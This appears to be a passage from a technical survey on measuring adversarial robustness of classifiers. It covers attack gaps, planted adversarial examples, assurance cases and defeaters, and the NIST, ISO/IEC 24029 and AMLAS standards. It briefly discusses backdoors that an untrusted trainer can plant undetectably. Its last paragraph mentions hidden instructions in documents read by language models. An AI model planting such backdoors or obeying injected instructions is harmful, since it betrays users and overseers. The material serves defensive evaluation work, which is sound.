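Suppose that an honest training method produces a model with an R of 100%. The dishonest version has an R of 0%, since every input has an adversarial example. If an efficient test gave noticeably different results for the two models, it could be used to distinguish them, which the assumption rules out. This applies to attacks, warning signs and planted examples, but not to complete verifiers, because they may take exponentially long.

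The proof matters directly to someone who receives a model from an untrusted trainer. It does not show that honestly trained models contain such weaknesses, only that a test of them has to rely on some assumption about how the model was produced. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples, which anyone might find and exploit without a key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it, by averaging the model's answers over random noise added to the input. This protects against changes up to a chosen size, but more noise makes the model less accurate, and a trainer who knows that size can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

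### Can the planted score estimate the attack gap?

The attack gap depends on s, the attack's success rate on naturally vulnerable images. If s and the clean accuracy C are known, the earlier formula gives the true robust accuracy as

R = C − (C − R_A) / s.

Using the score on planted examples as s can give a value that is too high or too low, as two of the cases above show.

ML-LOO's reported robust accuracy was 99%. Using the score of 26% as s would give an R of at least 96%, but the better attack showed that R was below 12%. The original attack had succeeded on at most about 1% of the vulnerable images, so the planted examples were much easier for it to find than the natural ones.

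For the teacher-guided defense, the original attack found 4% of the planted examples. If it had also found only 4% of the natural adversarial examples, the reported robust accuracy of 60.15% would require a clean accuracy below 63%, far below the 87.49% average for robust CIFAR-10 models. The attack was therefore almost certainly better at finding natural adversarial examples than planted ones.

Such differences have several causes. The planted image is in a random corner of the ball, while the locations of natural adversarial examples depend on training. An image may have many natural adversarial examples, and the attack needs to find only one. The new last layer also changes the loss that the attack uses. Above all, the tester chooses how hard the test is. In one experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image lowered the scores of PGD and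 Auto-PGD, while FAB still succeeded every time. The success rates of all three attacks on the original defense stayed the same.

SoundnessBench is an extreme case. Its very strong attacks found at most 54 of the 260 planted examples (21%), because the training hid the others from PGD. By contrast, a much weaker version of PGD succeeded on 57% to 89% of the naturally vulnerable images when used on the verified digit classifiers.

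Before using planted examples to estimate s, a tester would have to show that they are about as hard to find as natural ones. The tester could compare the two directly on networks small enough to verify, but even a close match there might not hold for larger networks or for defenses that mask gradients in other ways.

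## How standards and safety arguments can use an upper bound

Someone deciding whether to deploy a large model will usually have a robustness figure from attacks but no good estimate of that figure's error. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power justify such decisions with an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim, for instance that a system is safe in a particular setting. A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail.

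Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, illustrate defeaters with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: Tweety is really a bat.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but breaks the link to the claim: Tweety is a bird of a flying species, but too young to fly.

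### A claim that the evidence does not support

Suppose a tester runs several attacks on 10,000 images and argues as follows.

1. The model still classifies 60% of the images correctly.
2. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 61%.
3. Therefore, at least 59% of inputs are robust.

The third statement does not follow from the first two, because the interval describes R_A, not R. The argument relies on an unstated rule that an input is robust if the attacks fail on it. The attacks may have missed an adversarial example, and this possibility is an undercutting defeater for the rule.

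If the images are a random sample and the attacks stay within the limit, the same evidence does support two other claims:

- At most about 61% of inputs are robust to the changes that the threat model allows.
- The listed attacks, run with the stated effort, broke no more than about 41% of inputs between them, including inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack.

The first claim is about the model and holds however weak the attacks were, but the second covers only the attacks used, so it means little without their names, settings and running time.

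An upper bound from an attack can show that a model fails a robustness requirement, but not that it meets one. If a safety requirement states that at least 70% of inputs must be robust, an upper bound of 61% is a rebutting defeater (evidence that the safety claim is false), and no better attack could reverse the result. If the requirement is 50%, the same test doesn't show whether the model meets it.

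### What NIST, ISO and AMLAS ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning. In the current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that researchers have often tested defenses against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defenses. They call for testing with strong adaptive attacks and want designers to try to break their own defenses. They also write that a defense has to withstand unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones.

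Vassilev and colleagues recognize here that tests can miss attacks, but the guide's section on evaluation gives no way to estimate how many and does not mention sampling error. They deliberately leave open how an organization should use such evidence to decide whether to use a system. They do warn that many defenses have no provable guarantee, so organizations that rely on models in high-stakes settings may need safeguards beyond adversarial testing. As of March 2026, NIST had announced only small corrections to this edition.

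The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which can give a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3, which ISO (2025) has circulated as a draft, covers statistical methods, including attacks.

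The draft suggests measuring adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies at a fixed limit, with methods that include the single-step gradient attack and PGD. For tests that count failures, the tester sets a threshold in advance, and the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured failure rate is below that threshold. When the tests are attacks, this rule contains the same invalid step as the argument above. With a threshold of 40%, for example, the feature-scattering network that Gomes tested would pass under either the single-step attack or PGD but fail under AutoAttack.

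Elsewhere in the draft, ISO gives warnings that its short clause on attacks lacks. It describes statistical estimates of the probability of failure as "not sound", unlike formal proofs. It warns that tests of whether a system controlled by a network can reach a dangerous state may miss some sequences of events that lead there, and that the probability of missing them is hard to assess. It also advises testers to use an estimate based on slopes and extreme value theory, the same idea as CLEVER, to compare models but not as an absolute measure. The draft mentions confidence intervals only for the variation between models trained on different samples of the data, so it doesn't account for sampling error or missed attacks in the adversarial failure rate. In June 2026, ISO still listed Part 3 as a draft on which voting had closed, so the wording may change.

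*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed by the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, is a method for building a safety argument. The fifth of its six stages, verification, is the one relevant to attack figures. Paterson and colleagues' argument for this stage includes the claim that the model meets its safety requirement on the test data, and a separate claim that the test data are sufficient to verify what the requirement was meant to achieve where the system will operate.

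A measured 60% is evidence for the first of these claims, while doubt about missed attacks concerns the second. But the method treats the second claim as a matter of choosing good data. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect difficult cases with an "adversarial mindset", such as fog and poor light for a stop-sign detector. An attack, unlike fog, searches for the model's weaknesses and creates its test images as it runs, so whether those images are sufficient depends on how good the search was. The method has no separate claim about the search or about sampling error, although a developer could add both under the claim that the data are sufficient. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy still described AMLAS as having six stages in August 2026.

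### Confidence as doubts removed

Goodenough and colleagues propose a way to handle defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, that later work calls eliminative argumentation. Confidence in a claim grows as people identify defeaters and remove them with evidence or argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) accordingly defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a successful test adds no confidence until someone has identified the doubt it removes.

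If a reviewer has identified n doubts and removed i of them, Goodenough and colleagues write the confidence as i|n, read "i out of n". Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They identify six doubts, including that the experts reviewed an outdated design and that there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. They remove four, leaving two doubts, that the users in the trials were untypical and that the conditions of use were untypical, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

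The same method works for a robustness claim. For example, a hypothetical classifier compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its accuracy under attack is 60%, and its developer claims that at least 55% of inputs are robust.

| Doubt | Evidence against the doubt | Weakness of that evidence | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients are masked | BPDA handles the compression, a gradient-free attack breaks no further images, and the main attack finds 98% of planted adversarial examples | Planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones | Yes, in the developer's judgment |
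| The attack ignored the defense | The log shows that every attack ran on the whole system, including the compression | The tested version might differ from the released one, but a comparison of the files rules this out | Yes |
| Too little search | Doubling the iterations lowers accuracy only from 60.3% to 60.0% | Accuracy can level off and then fall sharply with a much larger budget | No |

Confidence in the claim is 2|3. A reviewer who did not trust the planted examples would put it at 1|3.

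The expression 2|3 means that two of three identified doubts have been eliminated, not that the claim has a 67% chance of being true. If the developer split the first doubt into "gradients are zero" and "gradients are noisy", the same evidence would give 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total is of little interest and concentrate on the remaining doubts, which also differ in importance. Too little search might overstate robustness by a fraction of a point, or by 46 points, as Yao and colleagues found when they increased their search budget on a k-winners-take-all network.

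Later work therefore recommends more than a count. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each doubt's possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including it, especially when someone dismisses the doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its developers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The developer in the example would have to search further or state that the search may have been too short.

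One objection is that removing every listed doubt does not address the doubts that nobody listed. A careful tester in 2018 could have ruled out all three kinds of obfuscated gradients without knowing about imbalanced gradients, which Ma and colleagues described two years later. Goodenough and colleagues agree that people can always find more doubts. They reply that every safety case is open to revision, that reviewers always stop at some point, and that their method lets others see where the reviewers stopped and why. One of the doubts in their keypad example is that the list of design errors is incomplete.

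The classifier's developer could likewise add the doubt "an attack may succeed for a reason not listed here", which would lower the confidence to 2|4. No attack could remove this doubt, because a failed attack is evidence only about the weaknesses it could have exploited. The reply convincingly defends the method's honesty, but it does not justify the 55% figure. Even if the developer removed every doubt, the count would not show how far R is below 60%.

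### When the argument needs a lower bound

Of the available options, only certification proves a lower bound on robustness. If a verifier proves 35% of the same 10,000 images safe, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 34% of inputs are robust. This claim does not depend on how well any attack searched for adversarial examples, but it does depend on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have returned false proofs.

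Cost is the main obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues note that formal methods are expensive in fields such as avionics and cryptography, so developers mostly use them where regulations require it. Randomized smoothing is a cheaper form of certification that adds random noise to the input and returns the most likely prediction. It provably protects against changes measured by Euclidean distance, even for models trained on ImageNet. However, it certifies only some of the test images and lowers accuracy, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one.

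A proof also covers only the changes that the threat model includes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. A certificate for small pixel changes would not have covered these changes.

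A developer who cannot certify a model might subtract a safety margin based on how much published figures fell when others re-tested them. The table applies several such margins to a measured robustness of 60%. The margins come from the 49 published figures that Croce and Hein re-tested and the 95 entries in the 2024 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Past figures | Margin, in points | Past models whose drop was within the margin | Resulting lower limit |
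|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' own tests, re-tested with AutoAttack | 10 | 36 of 49 | 50% |
| Designers' own tests, re-tested with AutoAttack | 30 | 41 of 49 | 30% |
| AutoAttack results, compared with the best known attack | 1 | 93 of 95 | 59% |

The last row would give the same 59% as the invalid argument. That figure may be reasonable for an ordinary adversarially trained network that meets the leaderboard's rules, but AutoAttack overstated the robustness of one dummy-class network by at least 29 percentage points. The margin therefore depends heavily on which past models the developer considers similar, and a new kind of defense may not closely resemble any of them.

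If the new model were a random draw from the same population as the 49, its drop would be equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. A margin that holds with 95% probability would have to equal the second-largest past drop, which was at least 40 points, so the lower limit would be 20% or less. This limit would still be a forecast of the model's accuracy under AutoAttack, not a bound on R, because the past drops don't include whatever AutoAttack missed.

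The developer can also make a narrower claim, such as the earlier one that the listed attacks broke no more than about 41% of inputs. This claim is true and others can check it, but a safety argument usually needs to cover attackers who choose their own methods. Vassilev and colleagues point out that testing can close off many routes of attack and make a successful attack take more effort than some attackers can manage. An assurance case that relies on this needs separate evidence about who the attackers are and what they can do. A large test budget alone is weak evidence, because a better method may need far less computation, as the attack on dummy-class networks did.

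A narrow claim can be enough if the rest of the system limits the damage from a successful attack. For language models that read untrusted documents, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers may assume hidden instructions can take effect, and divide the work among several models with different permissions. A safety argument for such a system can assume R is zero, so it depends on the permissions and needs no lower bound from the attack test.
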